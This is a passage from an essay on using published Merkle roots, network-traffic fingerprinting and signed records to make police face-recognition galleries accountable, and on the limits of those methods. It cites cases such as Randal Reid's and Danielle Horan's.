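An operator could commit to a clean gallery and search a different one. Courts could make this less useful by refusing warrant applications that rely on a face match without a proof against a published root, as the phones in Google's design ignore unsigned entries. But an officer who found a name in the other gallery could repeat the search in the committed one to get the proof, or could attribute the name to a "credible source", as the detective in Randal Reid's case did.

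Inspectors could also monitor the machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that hashes the network traffic of an AI computing cluster. The operator keeps a record of the inputs and outputs behind each hash, and a separate facility recomputes some of the outputs. Hashing traffic in smaller units means storing more hashes but recomputing less to check each one. With a single hash for a whole month, a check would mean recomputing the month's work.

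At a police search centre, an inspector could use the same method to check that the answers sent over the network came from the committed gallery. The device would miss any search that did not pass through it, such as one an officer ran on Clearview's website from a phone. The US agency that did not know its staff were searching an outside system could have passed this inspection.

No police force, border agency or vendor appears to have deployed any of these methods for a face gallery. Publishing a daily root would be the easiest to start with, because it needs only standard hashing software and 32 bytes of published data a day.

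### Whether the entries are true

A published Merkle root can prove that an entry existed by a certain date, but not that the entry is true. If staff record a photograph as "lawfully obtained", the root prevents them from backdating that entry after a complaint, but it is no evidence that they obtained the photograph lawfully. If Facewatch had published a root before Danielle Horan was told to leave the shop, it would have proved only that the false accusation of theft was on the list.

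Someone has to check each entry before it is added to a database. Rottier (2025) makes this point about databases of child abuse and terrorist material, whose reliability depends on how organisations verify what they include. The people who reviewed the main American list of abuse images provided evidence that no cryptographic proof about the list could have provided.

Outside parties could sign some of the facts about a gallery's pictures. The arresting force could sign the booking record, and the court could sign the case's outcome, so that the operator could not invent either. For scraped pictures, Goodrich and colleagues propose an "authenticated web crawler", a trusted program that signs a summary of the pages it visits. A face gallery built this way could prove that a picture was on a given page when the crawler visited. The signature would not show that the person in the picture had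 agreed, and in the EU, proof that a crawler had collected every face it found would be evidence against its owner.
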